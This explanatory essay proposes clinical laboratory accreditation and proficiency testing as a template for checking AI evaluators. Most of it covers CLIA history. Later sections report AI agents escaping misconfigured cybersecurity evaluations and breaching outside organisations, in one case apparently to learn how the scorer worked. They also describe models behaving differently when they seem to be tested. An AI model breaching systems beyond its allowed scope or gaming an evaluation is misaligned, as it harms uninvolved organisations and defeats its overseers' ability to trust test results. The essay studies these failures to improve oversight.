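# Clinical laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing as a template for AI evaluators

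## How medical laboratories are checked, and what would correspond in AI evaluation

Clinical laboratories test blood, urine, tissue and other human specimens to help physicians diagnose and treat patients. In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require any laboratory that tests human specimens for health purposes to hold a certificate from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. Congress passed the law after reports of deadly errors in reading Pap smears. Private bodies inspect many of these laboratories, and outside organisations send them test samples and grade the results.

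AI evaluation is a much younger field. An AI evaluator is an organisation or person that tests an AI model and reports on its capabilities (what it can do) or its dispositions (what it tends to do across situations, such as deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions). Developers and governments increasingly rely on these reports. Yet according to Krywko's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Laboratory oversight is one possible template, and the easiest way to understand it is to follow a single tube of blood.

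### One specimen and four checks

Suppose a physician suspects that a patient's potassium is dangerously high and orders a test. Potassium is the analyte, the substance or property that a test measures. A nurse draws the blood and labels the tube. At the laboratory, a technologist spins the tube to separate the cells from the fluid, then loads the tube into an analyser, which produces a number. The laboratory compares the number with the normal range and sends a report to the physician, who decides what to do.

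Daily internal quality control is the check closest to the specimen. Alongside patients' specimens, the technologist runs a control, a manufactured fluid for which the laboratory has an expected potassium value. If the reading falls outside set limits, the laboratory holds back patients' results until someone finds the cause. Quality control catches faults that arise from day to day, such as a spoiled reagent or a drifting calibration. It is weak against a fault that was present from the start, because if the laboratory based the expected value on its own analyser's past readings, that value contains the same error and the control still passes.

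In proficiency testing (PT), an outside provider sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades each laboratory's answers, which can reveal a long-standing bias. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* lists validating the whole testing process and the competence of the staff among PT's purposes. Laboratories must take part if they perform "nonwaived" tests (those too complex or risky for the law's lightest category) on any of a list of regulated analytes. They must run each PT sample on the same instrument or by the same method as patients' specimens, and the same number of times, and may not refer it to another laboratory.

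Proficiency testing grades the laboratory. When a provider sends out a sample for potassium testing, its only purpose is to find out whether the laboratory can measure the potassium correctly. No patient's treatment depends on the result.

A PT sample enters the process at the laboratory, so proficiency testing also cannot reveal errors made earlier. If a rough blood draw bursts red cells, potassium leaks out of them, and the analyser accurately reports a high potassium that the patient does not have. Proficiency testing also misses mislabelled tubes and reports sent to the wrong physician. In his lecture slides *So You Think You Know What “Diagnosis” Means?*, the pathologist Brian Jackson cites figures from the patient-safety organisation ECRI that diagnostic errors seriously harm 800,000 Americans a year and that most of these errors involve diagnostic testing. He lists wrong tests, specimen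 problems and miscommunicated results among the causes.

One of Jackson's cases shows the limits of proficiency testing. Laboratories stain breast tumours for hormone receptors to find out which patients will benefit from hormone-based therapy. The stains performed well in clinical trials overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When laboratories everywhere adopted them, they preserved tissue in different ways and used different cut-offs between positive and negative, and some tests missed receptors that were present. As a result, many women in the early 2000s went without a treatment that would have helped them. Jackson concludes that proficiency testing is critical. This is plainly right for the cut-off, because laboratories can read the same tissue and compare their results. Proficiency testing does less to control differences in preservation, because tissue is preserved before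 the reading starts.

Inspectors check things that proficiency-testing samples cannot show. They read a laboratory's procedures and quality-control logs, check the qualifications of its staff and ask what it did after failing a round of proficiency testing. They can discover that a technologist released patients' results after seeing a control fail, but they cannot tell whether a particular patient's potassium result was correct. A laboratory that passes inspection receives accreditation, a recognised body's finding that it is competent to do specified work. If CMS has approved the accrediting body, the laboratory counts as meeting the federal requirements, which is known as deemed status. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is a CMS-approved accreditor and also sells proficiency tests, according to its *CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI*.

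The federal certificate gives the government a register of laboratories, a director who answers for each one, and something it can revoke, but it doesn't measure anything. It is of little use against laboratories that never apply, since the programme relies largely on them to come forward. Neither the certificate nor any of the other checks establishes that the physician was right to order a potassium test.

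### How an AI evaluator judges a disposition

In AI evaluation, a model takes the place of the tube. For example, someone might want to know whether a new version of a model tends to deceive its users before the developer releases it.

An evaluator first needs access to the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and study outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written chain of thought, and white-box access includes its weights and internal activations. An evaluator may separately receive "outside-the-box" material: training data, documentation, or a variant of the model without its usual refusals. As of January 2026, most evaluators had black-box access, often for less than a few weeks and sometimes for days. Government institutes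 and a few non-profits had obtained more access in pilot exercises.

The evaluator then designs the test situations. A problem with a right answer can measure a capability, but measuring a disposition requires situations in which the model could either show it or not. Some are single prompts, such as a question to which the honest answer is unwelcome. Others are simulated tasks with many steps. For example, the evaluator might give the model the role of a bookkeeping agent, with a mailbox and a set of accounts, let it find an error it made, and see what it tells its supervisor. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the evaluator repeats each situation many times and changes the details.

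Every run leaves a transcript, which human readers or a second AI model (a "judge") score against a rubric. The measurement is the share of transcripts that show deception. It depends on readers' judgement rather than on an analyser, and readers differ. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement served as the reference. Disagreement is a bigger problem for some criteria than for others. Readers can check whether a clinical note kept the emergency instruction, but clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether the note is complete enough. Scoring deception involves both kinds of criteria.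 Records show whether the bookkeeping agent deleted an entry, but two careful readers may disagree about whether its summary was misleading.

Finally, the evaluator reports how often the behaviour appeared, under which conditions, and with what caveats. Most results reach the public through the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Brundage and colleagues find these accounts sparse and inconsistent. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and the criteria for passing or failing a model often remain implicit. Brundage and colleagues add that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, a limit that no reporting template can remove. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for better reports. It covers the auditors' expertise and any official accreditation, how many people worked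 on the evaluation and for how long, and the auditors' financial ties to the company under evaluation.

### Who the evaluators are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred full-time staff, concentrated in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. The private evaluators they name include METR (roughly 21 to 50 staff); Apollo Research (15 to 20), which concentrates on deception; SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; Irregular; and Transluce, which favours white-box methods. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. Government evaluators include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the larger UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI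 Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards.

Expectations of AI evaluators have since grown faster than the field. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. That same month, California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

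### The correspondence

| Role | Medical laboratory | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | Laboratory | AI evaluator |
| The thing under test | Specimen | Model version |
| The property of interest | Analyte | Disposition |
| The test of the tester | Proficiency-test sample | Planted-behaviour model |
| The party that asks for the result | Ordering physician | Developer or regulator |

A planted-behaviour model is one that somebody has trained to have a known hidden behaviour. If an evaluator examines such a model and reports nothing wrong, that is evidence about the evaluator, not about any commercial model. An evaluator's report that a new commercial model seldom deceives is equivalent to a laboratory's result for a patient. It is not evidence that the evaluator would have noticed deception if there had been any.

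The other laboratory checks have plausible counterparts. For quality control, an evaluator could score the same set of already-labelled transcripts before each job to detect whether a judge model's standards had shifted. Inspectors could read an evaluator's logs and ask what it did with results it could not explain, but it is often unclear whom they would inspect. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. More than 66 per cent of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the finding reflects how new the literature is more than how working evaluators operate. California's registry is the nearest thing to a certificate.

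The comparison in the table is weak in two places. A model may behave better if something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested, whereas a blood sample does not change in response to being tested. Recognizing a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the tasks were the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory.

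The comparison is also strained by who controls the specimen. In medicine, a patient supplies it, a physician orders the test, and both want an accurate result. In AI evaluation, the developer supplies the model version, usually arranges the test, often pays for it, and has a commercial interest in the result. Confidential contracts set the scope of the test, the evaluator's access and its right to publish. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Evaluators may also be unsure what they have tested. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version under heavy load without notice, and that outsiders have limited means of detecting this. The result is then like the potassium reading from burst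 cells, a correct measurement of the wrong thing. A regulator that orders its own tests removes part of the difficulty, but the developer still supplies the model.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

Several groups have proposed CLIA as a model for AI, nearly always for AI in hospitals. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Jackson, Sendak and colleagues (2025) start from the overlap between the quality management that laboratory tests require and what clinical AI would need. They would keep most of CLIA's principles, especially that an institution and its professionals are responsible for the quality of a technology for as long as they use it. They would adapt the requirements, which Congress and CMS wrote for laboratory testing, to AI tools in patient care, as a complement to more centralised regulation.

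In his slides, Jackson supports the proposal with the example of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, distributed by Epic, a maker of hospital record software. He says the algorithm had the wrong accuracy goal and lacked local validation, continuing calibration and proficiency testing across institutions. He expects AI to need even more layers of quality management than laboratories have.

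About a week later, Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) made a similar proposal in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, they value three features of CLIA: an accountable laboratory director, constant verification that a test is currently working, and scrutiny that rises with the test's complexity and the risk to the patient. They concede that the funding is unsettled and that software vendors will probably call the rules too burdensome. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), from the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), urges policymakers to build on existing laboratory frameworks and to give laboratories a central role in governing healthcare AI. Much of this advocacy comes from people who run laboratories or speak for them, who know the system from inside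 but would also gain from its extension.

All these proposals treat the hospital as the laboratory and the AI tool as the laboratory test. If CLIA were applied to AI evaluators instead, the evaluator would be the laboratory, the model would be the specimen, and the evaluator's own skill would be examined.

*Frontier AI Auditing* does concern evaluators of that kind, and Brundage and colleagues recommend both an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors". Their appendix of lessons from other fields covers food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing (hired attacks on a client's computer systems) and finance, but not medical laboratories. They come closest in the section on consumer products, where they note that accreditation bodies can certify the competence of testing laboratories. The section on finance describes a public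 board that inspects auditors' work. None of the six sections describes sending the tester a sample with a known answer.

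## The laboratory errors that led to federal rules

American laboratory rules grew out of two failures discovered about forty years apart. In the 1940s, pathologists found that laboratories gave different results for the same sample, which led to proficiency testing. In 1987, a newspaper reported that laboratories were missing cervical cancers and that women had died. That report led to limits on workload, second readings of slides and a requirement that every laboratory have a certificate.

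### Identical samples, different answers

In 1945 F. William Sunderman, a clinical laboratory scientist, returned from the war to his post at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. He and colleagues across Pennsylvania kept finding inaccurate results, and they sent one another serum specimens and compared their analyses, according to WSLH Proficiency Testing's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*, a history from the Wisconsin state laboratory. The results were worse than they had expected. The state medical society's laboratory committee then asked for a check on the most common chemical measurements in hospitals throughout the state.

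That survey took place in 1946, with volunteer laboratories in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, describe large differences between laboratories in blood chemistry and haemoglobin results, and report that most results were "unsatisfactory". They say there were 12 samples, while Eckfeldt, in *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, says there were 24, sent to 59 laboratories to be tested for seven substances. Volunteers cannot represent a whole country's laboratories, though they would probably do better than average. Comparing results between laboratories could expose consistent errors that a laboratory's own controls miss.

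Sunderman sat on the founding board of the College of American Pathologists (CAP). In November 1947, a CAP committee proposed a national survey of up to about 200 laboratories to find out how accurate they were, and planned to send them calibration standards later. *Seventy-five years of service* (Sullivan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1949 each mailing went to 650 participants, of whom some 500 returned results. The samples were glucose, urea, chloride and calcium dissolved in water, and cholesterol in chloroform, each at two concentrations. Because these were simple solutions, whoever prepared them knew how much of each substance they contained.

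This worked well for laboratories that wanted accurate results and did not know theirs were wrong, but it could do nothing about laboratories that declined to join.

### The 1967 Act and the 25 per cent figure

The federal government gained a direct interest in laboratory quality when Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, began paying for tests. Stanley Inhorn, who directed the Wisconsin laboratory at the time, recalled that officials who were going to pay for health services decided "they had to have standards". Medicare's rules and the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 made proficiency testing compulsory for some laboratories. The 1967 Act applied to those that took specimens across state lines.

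On 2 May 1967 Wilbur Cohen, a senior official of the federal health department, and D. J. Sencer, the director of the Communicable Disease Center (now the CDC), testified to Congress that the error rate in laboratory testing was as high as 25 per cent. Mahkorn (1995), in *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, a Heritage Foundation paper that argues for deregulating doctors' laboratories, says that Sunderman himself challenged the figure. The most recent data in Sencer's reply were Sunderman's own analyses from 1945, before laboratories took up proficiency testing. Twenty-two pathologists submitted testimony against the health department's claims. Rivers, Dobalian and Germinario (2005), in *A Review and Analysis of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendment of 1988*, likewise report that Congress passed the Act despite testimony that the figure lacked scientific support.

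The Wisconsin history confirms that the Pennsylvania survey featured in Senate hearings on the Act. Pathologists had collected those results to help one another improve, but two decades later officials used them as evidence against the profession. If AI evaluators set up a voluntary exchange of test samples, officials would probably use the results in a similar way.

The Act did not regulate most laboratories. Rivers and colleagues report that under 10 per cent were subject to federal quality standards, which excluded physicians' offices. Mahkorn's figures imply a similar proportion, with about 13,000 regulated laboratories and an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 in doctors' offices. Patients could not easily tell whether a regulated laboratory had tested their blood.

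### The Pap mills

In a Pap smear, a physician takes cells from the cervix, and a cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, screens the stained slide under a microscope for abnormal cells, which may be few among many normal ones. If the cytotechnologist misses abnormal cells and the laboratory has no system for re-reading negative slides, the patient is told she is healthy, and the mistake may stay hidden until she has symptoms.

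In February 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* published "False Negative", an investigation of medical laboratories. It opened with Janice Johnson, a 34-year-old mother of two who died of cancer without learning why it had been so severe. By Mahkorn's account, Bogdanich focused on Pap smears and on cholesterol screening in shopping malls, and attacked the lack of government regulation. A *Journal* article that year alleged that Pap tests missed cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40 per cent of the time. In December a television documentary in the Washington area claimed that laboratories used untrained staff and that cytotechnologists often had to review two to three times the recommended number of cases.

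*Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, gives the fullest official description of what had gone wrong. The office interviewed cytotechnologists and the physicians who specialise in the field. Professional bodies recommended that a cytotechnologist read 80 slides a day, but some cytotechnologists were reading 200 to 300. In an eight-hour day, 80 slides allow six minutes each, and 300 allow just over a minute and a half. Laboratories often paid by the case, so careful readers earned less than fast ones. Some cytotechnologists took a second shift at another laboratory, and some read slides at home without supervision.

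The laboratories responsible for the fatal errors were "Pap mills", which *A Woman's Worry*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes as high-volume businesses working under contract to state governments. Pap tests were cheap. In New York the average price was about $10 before the state tightened its rules in 1988, and it then tripled.

Laboratories caused only some of the missed cancers. The Inspector General's experts also blamed physicians who collected too few cells, left out clinical information or failed to pass the result on to the patient. The *Journal*'s figure of 20 to 40 per cent covered misses by the Pap test as a whole, so some probably occurred because the slide had no abnormal cells on it.

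Bogdanich also wrote about testing that no federal rules covered. According to Mahkorn, physicians' offices performed about half of all outpatient laboratory tests by 1986 and were the fastest-growing part of the industry.

### From the hearings to the statute

Congress held hearings through the spring and summer of 1988. The Los Angeles Times, in its news column *The Nation* (1988), reported that witnesses that year had described overworked, unqualified staff and inaccurate results that had led to deaths. In July William Roper, who ran the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA, now CMS), promised a House subcommittee new standards for laboratories and said the Pap smear rules might limit workloads.

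The Inspector General released a draft of the report while testifying. His staff had surveyed the certification agencies of all 50 states and found that HCFA seldom acted. It regulated about 12,000 laboratories and removed 78 from Medicare between 1985 and 1987, most of them entirely and the rest for particular kinds of test. Only 22 of the 78 lost their approval for failing proficiency tests. Some states accepted a score of 70 per cent, while others required 80. Only a tenth of the states gave Pap smears any special oversight.

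The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA) was slow to punish laboratories and had few penalties between a warning and expulsion from Medicare. One state surveyor complained of cases sent to the agency that "just die on the vine". Of 37 laboratories that HCFA removed from Medicare in 1987, either entirely or for one specialty, three kept receiving Medicare payments without interruption.

Congress passed the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* in October of that year. HHS introduced the cytology rules early, in March 1990, and published the main regulations in February 1992. CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) summarises the rules. Most of the provisions correspond to a complaint from the hearings or the Inspector General's report.

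| Failure | Rule in the 1988 statute or the 1992 regulations |
|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists read 200 to 300 slides a day | No more than 100 slides per person in 24 hours, over at least eight hours |
| Nobody re-read negative slides | A second reading of at least 10 per cent of each cytotechnologist's negative Pap slides |
| Earlier mistakes stayed hidden after a diagnosis | A review of the patient's available negative slides from the previous five years |
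| Cytotechnologists read slides at home | All screening on the premises of a certified laboratory |
| Most laboratories escaped federal rules | A certificate for every laboratory that tests human specimens for health purposes |
| Pass marks differed between states | Uniform grading of proficiency tests, with 80 per cent the usual pass mark |
| Regulators had few penalties short of termination | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation or per day, compulsory correction plans and charges for on-site monitoring |

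The limit on slides is the most direct of these answers. It applies to the person, so working a second shift elsewhere does not raise it, and people who work part time or have other duties get a proportionally lower limit. A reader who screens the full 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each, which is less time than the professional bodies recommended. For some liquid-based preparations, in which the cells cover half the slide or less, two slides count as one. But the rule is easy to enforce. The laboratory must record how many slides each person screened and for how many hours, and an inspector can check the figures without knowing how to recognise a cancer cell. Congress limited how many slides a person could screen, but none of the eight cytology standards in the statute deals with payment by the slide, which gave people an incentive to screen more.

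Re-reading a random tenth of the slides read as negative gives a patient whose cancer was missed only a one-in-ten chance of having her slide checked again. It works much better as a check on the cytotechnologist. If a cytotechnologist wrongly passes 20 abnormal slides in a year, a random tenth will contain two of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The second reader still has to notice the abnormality. The regulations also require the sample to include some patients at high risk of cervical cancer, which raises the odds of finding a mistake.

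Unlike the other two cytology rules, the five-year review uses a later diagnosis to check earlier work. When a laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or cancer, it must reread the same patient's negative slides from the previous five years. Some of those slides will have been read correctly the first time, and abnormal cells are easier to see when the reviewer knows the later diagnosis. The review can't undo a delay in that patient's treatment, but it can show that one cytotechnologist has repeatedly missed abnormal cells and that other women may need another test.

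Proficiency testing, introduced in the 1940s to address laboratory errors, now became a condition of certification for most laboratories. Each laboratory would receive five samples for each regulated analyte three times a year. For Pap smears, Congress also required tests of the individuals who read them, but this requirement didn't take effect nationally until 2005.

### What the critics said

Mahkorn's complaint about the numbers has merit. The 25 per cent figure rested on old data. In 1980 a senior CDC official, Joseph Boutwell, gave an error rate of 14 per cent for some of the most common tests. He later admitted that his estimates were much too high, but this correction got far less attention than the original claim. Mahkorn adds that one woman with cervical cancer testified to the Senate although an expert reviewer in her malpractice suit had found no laboratory error.

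In *Past now present with cytology PT* (CAP Today, 2005), the cytopathologist R. Marshall Austin said that comparisons with newer methods had since shown Pap smear error rates to be higher than people realised before CLIA. Austin had long experience of reading these slides and thought much of the law misguided, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the errors.

The evidence was much weaker for physicians' offices. A 1992 search of the medical literature found only one study of whether testing errors harmed patients. It covered 328 patients at a hospital and found that none had come to harm. There were no comparable data for physicians' offices. Congress had asked HHS for five studies of such questions by 1990, and according to Mahkorn the department had not started any of them when it issued the regulations. HCFA itself estimated that the rules would add $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion a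 year to the cost of testing. Congress therefore extended the law to tens of thousands of small laboratories because nobody was checking them, with very little evidence about how often they were wrong. This lack of oversight and evidence was a defensible reason to require registration and collect data, but a weaker reason to impose the full set of requirements at once.

Austin himself objected that the law misidentified the cause. Some large laboratories had pushed cytotechnologists, most of them qualified, to look at too many slides, which he called "largely a matter of bad laboratory management and corporate practices". This is a serious objection to testing individuals, because the test measures skill and the problem was haste. A cytotechnologist who finds every abnormal cell in ten test slides may still miss one on the 250th slide of the day. The objection doesn't apply to the cap on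 slides, which Austin considered probably the most significant improvement in the cytology rules.

Some critics denied that a new law was necessary. Mahkorn quotes the claim that federal officials already had jurisdiction over the Pap mills under the 1967 Act and could have closed any of them at any time. The Inspector General's findings partly support this claim. Officials could terminate laboratories, but they regarded this as a last resort and rarely did it. Appeals and re-inspections could drag on for years, and the Inspector General judged the federal standards for Pap tests inadequate. The new law provided smaller penalties and a limit on the number of slides, which officials were more likely to use.

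According to Reason, cytologists also argued that neither CAP nor the American Society of Cytology had accredited any of the offending mills. They wanted a rule requiring unaccredited laboratories to go through those programmes. Their claim may mean that accreditation kept standards up, but it may equally mean that the mills never applied, which would be an argument for making some form of oversight compulsory.

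### The evaluation incidents of 2026

AI evaluation had its own public failures in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI published an account in August, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

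The 2026 failures were mainly failures of containment. The testing itself harmed organisations that had no part in the evaluation, whereas in 1987 a woman went without treatment because a laboratory wrongly told her she was healthy. The medical equivalent of the 2026 failures would be a laboratory that correctly identified a patient's tuberculosis but let the bacteria escape into the building. Such a laboratory could still get full marks in proficiency testing.

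The Hugging Face case also had a measurement problem. METR, the evaluator, reported on 26 August that the agents seemed to have attacked the company mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A score from such a run is hard to interpret because it may reflect what the agents learned about the scoring as well as their skill at the task. An evaluator who wrongly believes a test environment is sealed is also wrong about the conditions under which the model acted.

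Containment requires rules for the test environment. Before a run begins, someone who did not build the environment should check that the model cannot reach outside systems. If a contractor builds it, the contract should name the person responsible for that check. Someone with authority to stop the run must watch it, and the evaluator should have a deadline for notifying any outside organisation whose systems the model reaches. Inspectors can verify most of this by reviewing records and testing the barriers.

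None of those rules would reveal that an evaluator had missed deception. If lawmakers write a scheme with only the 2026 incidents in mind, the tests may be well sealed but their findings unreliable. The Pap smear rules are a better guide to preventing unreliable findings. Under similar rules, a second reader could recheck a random tenth of the transcripts that a human or an AI judge had passed as clean. When a model deceives its users after release, the evaluator could review the transcripts behind its earlier favourable report, provided the rules had required it to keep them.

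The slide limit has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation. Outside evaluators usually have little time with a model, so they may also be tempted to hurry. A minimum period of access, or a maximum number of transcripts per reader per day, would be as easy to check as a count of slides. The professional bodies in cytology had 80 slides a day to start from, but nobody yet knows the right number for transcripts, which vary in length far more than slides do.

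## Sorting tests by risk and difficulty

A pharmacy that checks customers' glucose with a finger prick and a hospital laboratory that identifies bacteria both need a CLIA certificate, but their duties differ greatly because the rules become stricter as tests become more complex. A test's complexity category is the same wherever it is performed, so a simple urine dipstick carries light duties even in a large hospital laboratory.

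### The seven criteria

The current regulations, in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, divide tests into waived, moderate complexity and high complexity. To separate moderate from high, officials give each test 1, 2 or 3 points on each of seven criteria, for a total of 7 to 21. Tests that total 12 or less are moderate complexity, and those above 12 are high complexity.

The FDA scores commercial tests for complexity when it reviews them before sale, according to CDC's *Test Complexities*. A test counts as high complexity by default if a laboratory develops it in-house or modifies the manufacturer's instructions.

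The scores below are illustrative, not the FDA's. They compare a potassium measurement on an automated analyser with the identification of bacteria grown from a patient's specimen.

| Criterion | 1 point | 3 points | Potassium | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff can learn on the job | Specialised scientific knowledge | 1 | 3 |
| Training and experience | Minimal | Specialised or substantial | 2 | 3 |
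| Reagents and materials | Stable and prepackaged | Unstable, or measured by hand | 1 | 2 |
| Operational steps | Automatic or easily controlled | Close monitoring, precise timing or long calculations | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration, control and proficiency-testing materials | Stable; controls readily available | Unstable; controls may not exist | 1 | 2 |
| Troubleshooting and maintenance | Automatic or clearly described | Decisions and special skills | 2 | 2 |
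| Interpretation and judgement | Minimal | Extensive | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **9 (moderate)** | **17 (high)** |

The result for bacteria matches official practice. Medtech Insight, a trade publication, quotes the health department as saying that tests to identify organisms transferred from culture media had scored as high complexity.

Because the method adds the points, easy criteria can offset hard ones. A test with 3 points for knowledge, 3 for interpretation and 1 for everything else totals 11 and is rated moderate. A test with 2 points for every criterion totals 14 and is rated high.

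### Waived tests and provider-performed microscopy

Waived tests are not scored. The regulations describe them as simple tests that are cleared by the FDA for home use, are so simple and accurate that errors are very unlikely, or pose no reasonable risk of harm if performed incorrectly. The early list included urine pregnancy tests and home glucose meters. Manufacturers can apply to have other tests added, and the number of types of waived test grew from 8 in 1992 to about 80, according to CMS's web page on its *Certificate of Waiver Laboratory Project*.

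Provider-performed microscopy (PPM) is a subcategory of moderate complexity. A physician, dentist or "midlevel practitioner", such as a nurse practitioner, examines a specimen under a microscope during the patient's visit, for example to look for parasites. A test qualifies only if the specimen deteriorates or delay could make the result less accurate, and if no control material can monitor the whole process. These tests aren't necessarily easy, and because a control would not catch every mistake, the rules rely heavily on the practitioner's professional training.

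### What each certificate requires

| Certificate | Staff qualifications | Proficiency testing | Routine inspection | Share of laboratories, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | None under federal rules | None | None | 80% |
| PPM | Physician, dentist or midlevel practitioner | For regulated analytes | None | 9% |
| Compliance (moderate or high complexity) | Set by complexity | For regulated analytes | Every two years, by CMS or its agent | 6% |
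| Accreditation (moderate or high complexity) | Set by complexity | For regulated analytes | By a CMS-approved accreditor | 5% |

The percentages come from CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023), which excludes laboratories in states whose own licensing programmes CMS accepts in place of CLIA. CMS (2026) counts 308,833 registered laboratories, of which 17,297 are subject to compliance surveys every two years. If the 2023 share still holds, nearly 250,000 laboratories have a certificate of waiver. CMS counted 153,568 in 2012. Most of these sites are small, and in the early 2000s they performed less than a tenth of the country's tests.

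A waived site must register, pay a fee every two years and follow the manufacturer's instructions. Requirements for moderate-complexity laboratories are much heavier. The director may be a physician with laboratory experience, or someone with a bachelor's degree who has two years of laboratory training or experience, two years of supervisory experience and 20 hours of continuing education. Directors must visit each laboratory at least once every six months and may direct no more than five.

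According to CDC, the standards for high-complexity laboratories differ from those for moderate-complexity laboratories only in their stricter rules on staff. A score of 13 instead of 12 therefore changes who may perform and supervise a test, but it doesn't bring more proficiency testing or more frequent inspections. Some details may change soon, since CMS asked for comments by 14 September 2026 on updating the regulations, according to MLO's *CMS seeks public input for updating CLIA regulations* (2026).

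### What surveyors found in waived sites

*Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites* (Howerton, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) reports on visits that CMS and state surveyors made to 4,214 waived sites between 2002 and 2004. The sites' only technical duty was to follow the manufacturer's instructions, but 12 per cent did not have the current instructions, 21 per cent did not perform quality control as specified, and 6 per cent did not run the confirmatory tests that the instructions required for some results.

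Five per cent of the sites were performing tests that their certificates did not cover, mostly microscope examinations. Surveyors judged that some of these sites posed an imminent and serious threat to public health because they were doing more complex work without the required safeguards.

Staff turnover probably contributed. In the year before the survey, 43 per cent of sites had a change in the people who ran the tests. Only 2 per cent of directors and testing staff were trained laboratory professionals. A separate study in the Pacific Northwest found that 77 per cent of training took a day or less.

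The surveyors did not measure how often patients received wrong results, and Howerton and colleagues concluded that most sites tested correctly. The surveyors chose sites partly for convenience, and participation was voluntary, though few sites refused. An earlier pilot in ten states used a representative sample and reached the same general conclusions. The evidence is good enough to show that many sites did not use the test as the manufacturer intended, even though the waiver depends on their doing so.

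CMS can still inspect a waived site in response to a complaint, or at random to check that it performs only waived tests. The regulations also allow CMS to revoke a site's certificate. But *Pulling waived tests back*, published in CAP Today in 2005, reported that in practice CLIA offered no strong penalties against these sites unless patients were in immediate jeopardy or the site was testing beyond its waiver. CMS hoped education would work instead.

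### Difficulty is not the same as harm

A test's expected harm is roughly the probability of a wrong result multiplied by the harm a wrong result causes. All seven criteria concern the probability. If its errors are each ten times as harmful, a test that is wrong once in 1,000 uses has the same expected harm as one that is wrong once in 100.

A low risk of harm is only one of several ways a test can qualify for a waiver, so a simple and accurate test can be waived even if an error would be serious. Waived tests include prothrombin time, which measures how quickly blood clots and guides the dose of anticoagulants, and a test for HIV antibodies. Howerton and colleagues warn that errors in such tests can have serious consequences for patients.

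Scoring difficulty makes practical sense because the FDA can judge it from a test's instructions, whereas harm depends on the patient and on what the physician does with the result. Difficult tests also probably go wrong more often. But scoring difficulty works less well when untrained staff use a simple test carelessly, or when the result has serious consequences.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

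The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are the nearest thing to a set of tiers for AI evaluation. They rank audits of AI companies by how much access the auditor has and how little the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
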